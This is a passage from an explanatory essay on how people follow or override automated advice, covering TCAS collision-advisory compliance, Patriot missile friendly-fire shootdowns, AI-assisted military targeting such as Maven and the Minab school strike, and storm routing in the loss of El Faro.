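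The first analysis, now called Method A, compared each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed the advisory required. By this measure, pilots followed only 38% of advisories. In 34% of cases, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction, but this may not mean that a third of pilots did the reverse of what TCAS advised.

Most pilots whom Method A counted as not following a TCAS advisory had not ignored it. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. She takes the permitted five seconds to react, then begins to level off at the expected acceleration. Method A measures the climb three seconds later, when it has slowed by about 1,450 feet per minute, to about 650. The pilot has responded as the designers of TCAS assumed she would, but Method A counts her as not following the advisory.

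Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised Method B, which accounts for the aircraft's vertical speed when the advisory began. It allows the pilot five seconds to react, then assumes the standard acceleration, with a tolerance of 300 feet per minute for errors in the radar data. The pilot in the example passes if her rate of climb has fallen below about 950 feet per minute. A response counts as opposite only if the vertical speed has *changed* in the wrong direction since the advisory.

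Method B's headline result of 55% came from a smaller set of 894 advisories. The breakdown by country of registration covers the same 1,029 advisories under both methods, so adding up its figures gives a fairer comparison.

| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 388 (37.7%) | 561 (54.5%) |
| Too weak | 247 (24.0%) | 318 (30.9%) |
| No response | No such category | 94 (9.1%) |
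| Opposite | 348 (33.8%) | 10 (1.0%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4.5%) | 46 (4.5%) |

Both columns describe the same pilot actions. Allowing for reaction time and acceleration raises the adherence rate by 17 percentage points and removes nearly all opposite responses. Measuring later has a similar effect on Method A, raising its adherence rate to 55.1% at 12 seconds, while Method B's rate hardly changes, at 53.7%. Some advisories had ended by then, so the later figures cover fewer cases. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may overcount opposite responses, but they want data recorded on board aircraft before deciding which method is better.

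Under Method B, compliance is still often poor, mostly with the more demanding advisories. In the same 1,029 cases, pilots followed about 63% of advisories to level off, but only 31% of advisories to climb or descend. Pilots in level flight complied least. Of the 38 told to climb or descend, two followed the advisory and 24 did not respond at all.

Extra time did not much improve responses to climb advisories. Of the 35 pilots who had not responded to one after eight seconds, 20 had still not responded after 12, and two had started to move the wrong way. For the other 13, the advisory had ended. These pilots seem more likely to have decided not to climb, or to have missed the advisory, than to have reacted slowly. The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, and it is impossible to tell from radar whether a pilot refused an advisory or missed it.

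The type of operation seems to matter more than where the aircraft is registered. Under Method B, airline crews followed 59% of advisories and business-jet crews followed 40%, while the rates for aircraft registered inside and outside the European safety agency's member states differed by only three percentage points.

More recent public figures are hard to find. Airlines often assess their own crews but, as Drozdowski and Michalski note, do not usually share the results. The airline association IATA said it would add Method B measures to its flight-data dashboard in 2025, and SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) covers software for measuring compliance. Airlines may therefore come to measure compliance in the same way.

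### Does following an advisory keep aircraft further apart?

Michalski and Drozdowski also compared the vertical gap between the aircraft at their closest point. They included only encounters in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The table gives the average vertical gap for each response under Method B, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Response | Climb | Descend | Level off from a descent | Level off from a climb |
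|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 625 ft (2) | 393 ft (5) | 688 ft (17) | 667 ft (7) |
| Too weak | No cases | 336 ft (3) | 767 ft (7) | 855 ft (8) |
| No response | 297 ft (17) | 250 ft (9) | 512 ft (9) | 792 ft (1) |
| Opposite | 129 ft (1) | 69 ft (1) | No cases | No cases |

For climb and descend advisories, the results favored following them. The smallest gap after a pilot followed one was 327 feet, whereas one pilot who did not respond to a climb advisory passed within 24 feet of the other aircraft's height. But only seven pilots in this comparison followed a climb or descend advisory. The report's summary says that the results confirm a safety benefit, but its conclusions state, more accurately, that there were too few cases for statistical significance.

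For advisories to level off, weak responses were associated with larger gaps between aircraft than correct responses were. This does not mean that pilots should respond weakly, because TCAS often issues these advisories when two aircraft are heading quickly for altitudes 1,000 feet apart. It projects their current speeds and calculates a risk of collision, although both crews intend to level off in time. In one case, the pilot complied more than 20 seconds after the advisory, and the aircraft still passed 952 feet apart.

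The comparison may also favour the pilots who carried on. A pilot who levels off promptly may stop more than 1,000 feet from the other aircraft and so be left out of the sample, while a pilot who continues to the cleared altitude is included with a gap of just under 1,000 feet. Michalski and Drozdowski did not try to estimate what would have happened in each encounter without TCAS, which would be necessary to find out how often pilots were right to follow it.

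A EUROCONTROL study gives better evidence that overriding can be dangerous. It examined 90 cases in which aircraft came too close en route in European airspace. In two of the seven most severe, a crew had not followed a resolution advisory, and only luck prevented a collision.

### Why pilots say they override

The best source on pilots' reasons for not following resolution advisories is a survey in the same EUROCONTROL study. IATA supported the survey, and 3,800 pilots answered it. Of these, 1,387 had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years. Among those who also answered the next questions, 14.7% had failed to follow at least one advisory or had not followed it precisely. EUROCONTROL estimated from their answers that pilots did not follow about 11% of advisories.

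The survey figure is far below the 45% in the radar study. Pilots may not want to report breaking a rule, even anonymously, and 28% of those who admitted to an override did not say how many times they had done it. Many may also not know that they responded too weakly. If weak and excessive responses count as following, the radar figure for not following falls to 10%. This matches the survey partly by coincidence, because about half of the departures that pilots reported were also manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. Earlier estimates ranged from 1% to 35%, and the lowest came from keyword searches of incident reports.

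Of the 131 pilots who gave a reason for not following the advisory, 59 (45%) said they could see the other aircraft or were avoiding it visually. Another 20 said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 14 said they were too close to the ground. Only six said they did not trust TCAS, and five blamed a conflicting instruction from a controller. Campaigns to increase trust in TCAS, or to stop pilots from following a controller over TCAS as one crew did before the Überlingen collision, would therefore not address most of the overrides.

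EUROCONTROL judged that about 38% of the overrides might have been legitimate, including those made near the ground, on parallel approaches or when the advisory was too short to follow. Seeing the other aircraft accounted for 59 of the remaining 81 overrides (73%).

A pilot who can see the other aircraft does not have time to check what she sees, even though it seems to give her information that TCAS lacks. EUROCONTROL says she has little chance of telling whether that aircraft triggered the advisory or where it is going. In one of its examples, a crew kept descending towards an airport with a light aircraft in sight, and the light aircraft then turned and descended towards them. In another, a crew ignored an advisory to descend because the other aircraft was climbing from below and they thought descending would increase the risk. Judged by what these crews could have known, most such overrides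 are under-reliance, including the many that end harmlessly.

A pilot may also draw the wrong lesson from ignoring an advisory and passing the other aircraft safely. She learns that she can trust her eyes, though she would probably have passed safely whatever she did. Pilots receive so few advisories in a career that she may never have an encounter that shows her she was wrong.

The altitude data only partly support this explanation. Of the advisories that pilots in the survey said they had not followed, 46% came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13.5% of those they had followed. Pilots near an airport are more likely to see other aircraft and have more reason to worry about the ground. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that compliance with climb advisories was just as poor at high altitude. Under Method A, pilots followed only four of 28 above 29,000 feet. Visual overrides may explain much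 of the noncompliance that pilots remember, while poor flying technique or surprise explains more of the noncompliance recorded on radar.

Penalties do not explain much either. Overriding an advisory breaks international and company rules, so any blame should push pilots towards following it. But following can take more effort than overriding, because a pilot may have to disconnect the autopilot, fly by hand and perhaps abandon a landing. A pilot in cruise can override TCAS by doing nothing, whereas Beebe needed a physician's approval to override her sepsis alert. EUROCONTROL also lists pressure not to delay the flight as something that could affect a crew's response.

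### Training

Most pilots practise responding to TCAS, but the practice is easier than a real advisory. In the survey, about 84% of pilots who had not followed an advisory in flight were tested every year, compared with 90% of those who had. The groups differed more in whether their instructors warned them that a simulator exercise would include an advisory. Instructors did so for 58.5% of the pilots who had not followed one in flight and 46.2% of those who had. EUROCONTROL suggests that pilots who train without warning react better, which is plausible because they also have to cope with surprise in flight. But airlines that surprise their pilots in training may also train them better in other ways.

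Pilots also get less practice with the hardest advisories. EUROCONTROL found that training seldom covered advisories that send an aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, and no pilot reported training for a reversal. In the radar study, pilots failed to respond correctly to more than half of the advisories that strengthened or reversed an earlier one, although there were few of these. By then the first manoeuvre has failed and the pilot has 2.5 seconds to respond, so she relies almost entirely on practice.

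### When the autopilot flies the advisory

Airbus offers an autopilot and flight director mode for TCAS as a way to avoid slow or missing responses. If the autopilot is engaged, it flies the advisory itself; otherwise, the flight director shows the pilot what to do. By 2017 the function was available on every Airbus type except the A340. According to EUROCONTROL, the manoeuvre starts without delay and has proved equivalent to the standard pilot response. After the conflict, the system guides the aircraft back to its selected altitude.

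When the autopilot flies the advisory, the pilot can still override it by disconnecting the autopilot, but doing nothing now means following the advisory instead of overriding it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues found that when corrections took more effort, people made fewer of them, both good and bad. Automatic execution should likewise eliminate most weak, late and missing responses, along with some overrides that would have been right.

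If the reasons pilots gave in the survey apply to the 11% of advisories that they did not follow, roughly seven in every hundred advisories went unfollowed without a valid reason. In another two or three, the pilot had a reason that EUROCONTROL thought might be legitimate, such as nearby ground, the limits of the aircraft or a false alarm. The remaining one or two ended too soon to follow. An autopilot that flew every advisory would correct the seven, but unless the pilot intervened, it would also fly the two or three that pilots may have been right not to follow.

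The harm from following a wrong advisory depends on why it is wrong. On a parallel approach, the aircraft may climb away from a safe landing, which wastes fuel and time and gives the controller another aircraft to fit in. In crowded airspace, a needless manoeuvre can create a conflict with a third aircraft. False advisories also occur, for example when TCAS tracks the aircraft's own transponder or receives corrupted data. The autopilot would start following a false advisory immediately, and the pilot would have to notice the error and take over within seconds, which is hard for someone who has stopped expecting to fly advisories manually.

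Engineers have dealt with some of the dangerous cases in advance. TCAS issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground and no descend advisories below about 1,100, even when the autopilot is flying. It also stops issuing resolution advisories during a ground or wind-shear warning. The pilot remains responsible for dangers the engineers did not foresee. Automatic execution still seems worthwhile for collision warnings, because ignoring a correct advisory is far more harmful than following an unnecessary one, and pilots rarely improve on TCAS in five seconds. The case would be much weaker for a system with more false alarms or less harmful misses.

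Airbus has also tried to reduce the number of needless advisories. If a traffic advisory has sounded and the autopilot or flight director is on, its alert prevention function slows an aircraft's climb or descent as the aircraft nears its selected altitude. This keeps TCAS from projecting a collision between two aircraft that were going to level off anyway. Advisories to level off made up about two-thirds of those in the radar study, so the function could spare pilots many of the choices they now face.

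### How ACAS X computes its advice

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS that the US Federal Aviation Administration has funded since 2008, is also meant to reduce unnecessary advisories. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS by hand. For ACAS X, they specify a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties, with a very high penalty for a collision and lower ones for alerts, reversals and other disruption. A computer then uses *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from possible outcomes, to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. It stores the results in a large table before the system flies.

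In flight, ACAS X takes new measurements about once a second. Because the measurements are imperfect, it calculates a range of possible positions and speeds for each aircraft and the probability of each. It uses these to look up the best action in the table, which may be to issue no advisory. Choosing the best action involves much the same comparison of expected losses as the formula for the override threshold, repeated across a vast number of situations. The table does not change during a flight, so the system does not learn from the pilots who follow or override it.

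In 2017, EUROCONTROL expected ACAS X to be safer than TCAS and to issue fewer unnecessary alerts. Each advisory would then be more likely to matter, and a pilot who knew this would have less reason to ignore one. But most pilots who overrode TCAS said that they could see the other aircraft, not that they distrusted the system, and a better system does not change what pilots can see.

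## Patriot missile crews and AI-assisted targeting

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Both times, the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A Patriot crew can kill people on its own side by following a false alarm, or lose the people it is protecting by ignoring a true one. By contrast, an airline pilot who follows a false collision warning usually loses a few hundred feet of altitude.

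Patriot followed rules that engineers had programmed, so these shootdowns are not evidence about AI. Armed forces now also use AI to nominate targets, in conditions that differ from Patriot's mainly in the source of the time pressure.

### One minute to decide

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired and killed both men on board the Tornado.

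The RAF's board of inquiry found that several failures had left the Patriot crew with little evidence against the alarm (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The battery could also have checked for a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

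The crew could still have waited. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is hard for people who think a missile is coming at them, and the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on false alarms. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

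### Firing by consent or by exception

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement (firing by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (firing by exception). Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air-defence systems, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Public accounts don't make clear which mode the battery was in when it shot down the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew launching the missile, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

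The modes differ in what happens when the operator is too slow, distracted or confused to act. Suppose she fails to act in time with probability s in either mode, and otherwise decides correctly. The terms p, L and M mean the same as in the override threshold formula.

expected loss when firing by exception = s × p × L

expected loss when firing by consent = s × (1 − p) × M

Firing by exception is better when p is below M / (L + M), which is the override threshold for an operator who faces no personal penalties. The better default is therefore the one you would choose if there were no operator. How often the operator fails to act in time affects how much the choice of default matters, but not which default is better. The choice matters a great deal to a crew facing 20 missiles at once but little to one with an hour to think.

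### An order to get ready

The second shootdown happened after Patriot units had adopted a restriction meant to prevent a repeat of the first. Hawley writes that units put their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April, Patriot operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile near Karbala. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare them, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the apparent missile was a false track caused by radar interference, and the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.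 The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The new restriction gave the battalion a chance to stop and think before giving an order, but that order sounded like a preparatory step, so the director could consent to firing without realising it.

By contrast, Central Command's summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), states that two batteries and the command centre mistook the jet itself for a missile, and that the centre ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that investigators found violations of launch procedures, but gives no details. Central Command said that nobody would face discipline, but Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, which placed blame on the last human in the chain. Neither account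 establishes how many seconds the crews had.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its controllers' authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for authorisation, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, there were no more missiles to shoot at. Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes it as a better solution than standby.

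### Four thousand friendly flights for each missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared nine engagements of enemy missiles with about 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days, a ratio it put at 4,000 to 1. Ignoring that ratio, an error called base-rate neglect, could badly mislead a crew.

The table below assumes that Patriot recognises 99% of enemy missiles. The misclassification rates are also assumptions, chosen to show how much the results depend on them.

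| Assumed rate of friendly sorties classified as missiles | False alarms per 4,000 sorties | True alarms per enemy missile | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.99 | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 4% |

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war, nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft. The units fired on fewer than 0.01% of friendly sorties, but 18% of their engagements destroyed a friendly aircraft.

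This doesn't mean crews should have ignored the alarms. With p at 18% and no other information, an operator should fire unless she considers losing a friendly aircraft more than four and a half times as bad as letting a missile through. A missile that hits a crowded camp can kill far more people than a fighter carries.

But the 18% combines two kinds of alarm. Ten of the engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and nine of those were real. The only supposed anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is very little evidence, but the RAF board similarly said that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. On these numbers, firing by exception is defensible for ballistic missiles, but firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile should have required consent and, if possible, a pause.

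In the F/A-18 case, matching reports from the two batteries made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to Central Command's summary. To judge how much confidence the match justified, the crews needed to know whether the batteries' errors were independent. In the middle row of the table, 29% of alarms are false. If the second battery's errors are independent of the first's, its agreement reduces that to about 0.004%. But if the second battery repeats the first one's mistakes half the time, perhaps because the same interference affects both, agreement reduces it only to 17%.

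### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Hawley traces the crews' trust to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to destroy Iraq's Scud missiles and the Army grew complacent. But congressional and independent analysts later concluded that Patriot might have missed every Scud, according to the Los Angeles Times' 2003 article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

The Army also had evidence from operational tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this information never reached the crews' training. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had described the dangers of relying on automatic mode. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

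The Army had reduced its crews' training and experience. An Army board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". A crew could pass its evaluations by performing procedures correctly, without having to work out whether an ambiguous track was a missile or a friendly aircraft.

Hawley calls the result automation bias. The term fits Skitka's students better, since they followed a computer while looking at gauges they knew to be right. The Patriot crews had learned from their instructors and commanders that the system was reliable, and they had few other instruments to consult. With greater vigilance, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have waited, but it would still have lacked the codes and communications equipment.

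Staying vigilant was also hard. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise an automatic system in this way, and argues that a system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. The Army has since taught crews that Patriot can be wrong and how to question its classifications. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

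### The case for speed

Even so, Hawley favours a high level of automation against mass missile attacks. Parts of a ballistic missile engagement are too fast and complex for a person to control. A crew that trusts the system too little and insists on approving every step could be overwhelmed, and the people it is defending could die.

Patriot also performed well against the missiles it was deployed to stop. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot units did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

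A heavier attack strengthens the case for automatic fire because operators miss more decisions and a larger share of the alarms are real. If there were 400 friendly sorties for each missile instead of 4,000, the share of alarms that are false in the middle row of the table would fall from 29% to about 4%. The Board thought automatic operation suited heavy attacks but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003. It recommended more operator control, partly because it expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. Those crews might have to change modes during a battle, and the tactical director's order shows how easily someone can lose track of the mode.

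Better automation would not solve the problem of isolated crews. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook American F/A-18s for threats and fired on them. The ship had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and investigators cited a lack of joint training and crew members' failure to challenge one another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. In March 2026, a coalition partner's air defences shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait, as Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) recounts.

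### When AI nominates the target

A Patriot crew has to decide before the missile lands. People who select targets for an air campaign often have no such limit, because buildings don't move. Commanders set most of their deadlines, although they may also have to act quickly to hit a moving target or achieve surprise.

The best-known claims about rushed approval concern Lavender, an Israeli system. Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

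The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence rather than a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about what analysts did in practice as well as what the rules required, so outsiders cannot settle the matter without the approval records.

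If Abraham's sources are right, the short reviews saved little time. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. A team of 100 analysts could finish the longer reviews in eight working days. Checking a target's sex would also miss most of the important errors, such as flagging a male rescue worker because his communications resembled a militant's.

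The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and presents possible targets and ways to strike them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions (quoted in Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets.

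Nobody has published how long those humans spend on each target. In an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people had taken six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the previous Gulf war, and that one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. Taken literally, that is less than two and a half minutes per target over two 40-hour weeks. Sankar was promoting his company's product and describing planning rather than final approval. But officials familiar with a Pentagon inquiry also said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

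GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) recounts the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's description of an Army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the system had flagged each target. Repeated acceptance could be reasonable if the targets were nearly always right, but Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was right less than 30% of the time. By the formula for joint accuracy, an analyst's accuracy would fall from 84% to 72% if she deferred to Maven in half of their disagreements. Maven has changed since, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in Iran, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

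A correct detection can also lead to a bad strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 case in Syria in which Maven correctly detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander, who had to judge who was in it, called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

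### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Pentagon investigators put the number of children killed at 123, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, another account of Bloomberg's reporting. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late September 2026, so what follows relies on unnamed officials.

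The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as military. Satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. The officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

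That is an error of omission. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, so staff and Palantir seem to have had different ideas of what the system was checking.

More time at the same screen might not have helped, because the warning was in another database. Someone needed to check recent images of the site. The Pentagon had teams whose work included mapping civilian surroundings, but it had cut their staff, and no team member reviewed Minab before the attack.

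The officials also said that the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A commander could reasonably argue that delaying the whole assault would have given Iran time to react, but leaving one doubtful building off the list for a day would have been a much smaller setback. Defense One infers from the strike that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate it. That is plausible, although the database had been wrong for years before the rush to finalise targets.

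Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some. The tools should catch errors like this one if they have access to the right data, but they may also lead staff to assume that an unflagged target has passed a check.

It is not known how often people follow Maven's recommendations overall, or what share of the targets they accepted were right. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes Maven has aided is also classified. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that after strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official credited AI with helping to identify the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know". The retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports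 targeting and AI that controls it. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening without records of what people rejected and why.

### Does experience with AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most likely to defer to a machine in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, using samples meant to be representative of each population. Participants had to identify aircraft, much as the Patriot crews did. Some were told their advice came from a human analyst and others that it came from an AI, and descriptions of the adviser's competence also varied. The researchers examined how participants' willingness to change their answers related to their knowledge and experience of AI.

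People with the least experience were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most experienced. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The difficulty of the task, their confidence and how the adviser was described also affected whether people followed the advice.

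Horowitz and Kahn measured people's experience of AI rather than assigning it, so people who knew more about AI may have been more careful for other reasons. A course in AI might not have the same effect, and could even do harm if it took people only from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little.

The survey is a weaker guide to how crews behave in combat. Its participants were members of the public who faced no incoming missile, had no commander waiting and had nobody to protect. Deadlines had mixed effects on reliance in the experiments on time pressure, so the survey could overstate or understate the bias in a missile crew. Soldiers also train on a particular system for months. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have been very familiar with automation in general and still not have known that Patriot might mistake a descending aircraft for a missile.

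## Remote guidance for ships and automated vehicles

A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A ship's captain deciding whether to sail around a storm may have a day, long enough to read several forecasts and consult other officers. But the safer route is often slower, and the lost time costs money.

With automated vehicles, a person in a remote centre advises the machine, which reverses the usual roles. That person may have only seconds for each vehicle, and a wait that only annoys the passenger when one vehicle is stopped can block a street when hundreds are waiting at once.

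### What a late arrival costs

A large ship usually has an appointment at its destination. The port reserves a berth, tugs and a pilot (a local navigator who boards the ship to guide it in). A ship that misses its slot may have to anchor until the next one, while dockworkers and lorries wait ashore. According to The Nautical Institute's *Time pressures in the maritime industry*, a guide for shipowners, a port may also give a ship waiting at anchor very little time to come alongside, and may give the berth to another ship if the crew asks for more.

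The contract determines who pays for a delay. A charterer who hires a ship by the day loses money when the voyage takes longer. If the charterer pays a fixed sum for carrying the cargo, the owner loses money, because the ship could have been earning elsewhere. The crew can try to make up time by speeding up, but fuel use per mile rises roughly with the square of a ship's speed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a captain plans to cover 1,200 nautical miles at 20 knots. A routing service ashore recommends a route 160 miles longer to avoid a storm. The detour takes eight more hours and burns another $16,000 of fuel. The port will hold the ship's slot for only two hours, and the next slot is 12 hours after the original one, so the ship would dock 12 hours late. The owner would pay late charges of $5,000 an hour, or $60,000. Meeting the storm on the direct route would do $2 million of damage.

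The longer route is worthwhile if it costs less than $2 million multiplied by the chance of meeting the storm.

| What the longer route costs | Total | Worthwhile if the chance of meeting the storm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fuel only | $16,000 | 0.8% |
| Extra fuel and the missed slot | $76,000 | 3.8% |
| Extra fuel at 21.9 knots, which saves the slot | $44,000 | 2.2% |
| Extra fuel, the missed slot and a personal penalty worth $200,000 to the captain | $276,000 | 13.8% |

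Even if following the recommendation would make the ship miss its slot, the captain should override it only if she is more than 96% sure that the storm will miss the ship. Speeding up, if the engine can manage it, would reduce the delay from following the recommendation.

The delay cost in this example rises in steps. A ship that arrives one hour late incurs no charge, but one that arrives three hours late is charged for 12 hours. If a captain has already missed her slot, the longer route therefore costs only the extra fuel, as long as she makes the next slot.

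In the last row, the captain damages her own prospects if she follows the recommendation and arrives late. If the chance of meeting the storm is between 3.8% and 13.8%, this penalty leads her to take the direct route even though her employer would lose less from the detour. Fear for her own life makes her more likely to take the detour, which is one reason to expect captains to be more careful than this calculation suggests.

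### The loss of El Faro

The American cargo ship El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the evening of 29 September 2015. It sailed into Hurricane Joaquin and sank on 1 October, killing all 33 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and its partners recovered a recorder with more than 26 hours of data and conversations from the bridge. The NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) uses this recording to reconstruct the captain's decisions. The case does not involve AI, because the ship used an older kind of weather software.

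The investigators thought it was reasonable for the captain to leave port, because he had several ways to avoid the storm. He could turn through passages in the Bahamas to reach the Old Bahama Channel, a sheltered but longer route along the north coast of Cuba. He had many hours to decide, but he lost an option each time the ship passed one of these passages.

Bulletins from the National Hurricane Center reached the bridge by satellite with little delay, but they were text, so officers had to plot the storm's coordinates by hand. The captain preferred the Bon Voyage System (BVS), commercial software that drew the storm on a chart. BVS used the same centre's data, but it was usually about six hours old by the time the file reached the captain's email, and he had to download each file himself.

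The supplier sent a weather file just after 11 p.m. on the night before the sinking. The captain downloaded it at 4.45 a.m., when its information was about 12 hours old. A current bulletin arrived within minutes, and he complained of "conflicting reports as to where the center of the storm is". The NTSB thinks he most likely did not realise that the bulletin was newer than the file. It also found that the company had no effective programme for training officers to use BVS.

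The hurricane was moving at about five knots, so it could travel 60 miles in 12 hours. Earlier in the voyage, the captain had expected to pass about 60 miles south of its eye. BVS files included forecasts as well as past positions, so the old file was not necessarily wrong by 60 miles, but storms like Joaquin are hard to forecast. Even current information could be inaccurate. The bulletin that arrived at 4.47 a.m. placed the hurricane 11 miles from the ship, while later calculations placed it about 28 miles away, according to the NTSB's illustrated digest, *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*.

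The captain's officers told him what the newer bulletins contained, so stale data cannot fully explain his choice. At 11.13 p.m., the third mate telephoned to warn that the ship would be 22 miles from the storm's centre at 4 a.m., with winds of 100 knots, and suggested turning south. At 1.20 a.m., the second mate also suggested turning south. The captain refused both times and did not come to the bridge. The NTSB concluded that the ship was receiving enough weather information for him to choose a safe route.

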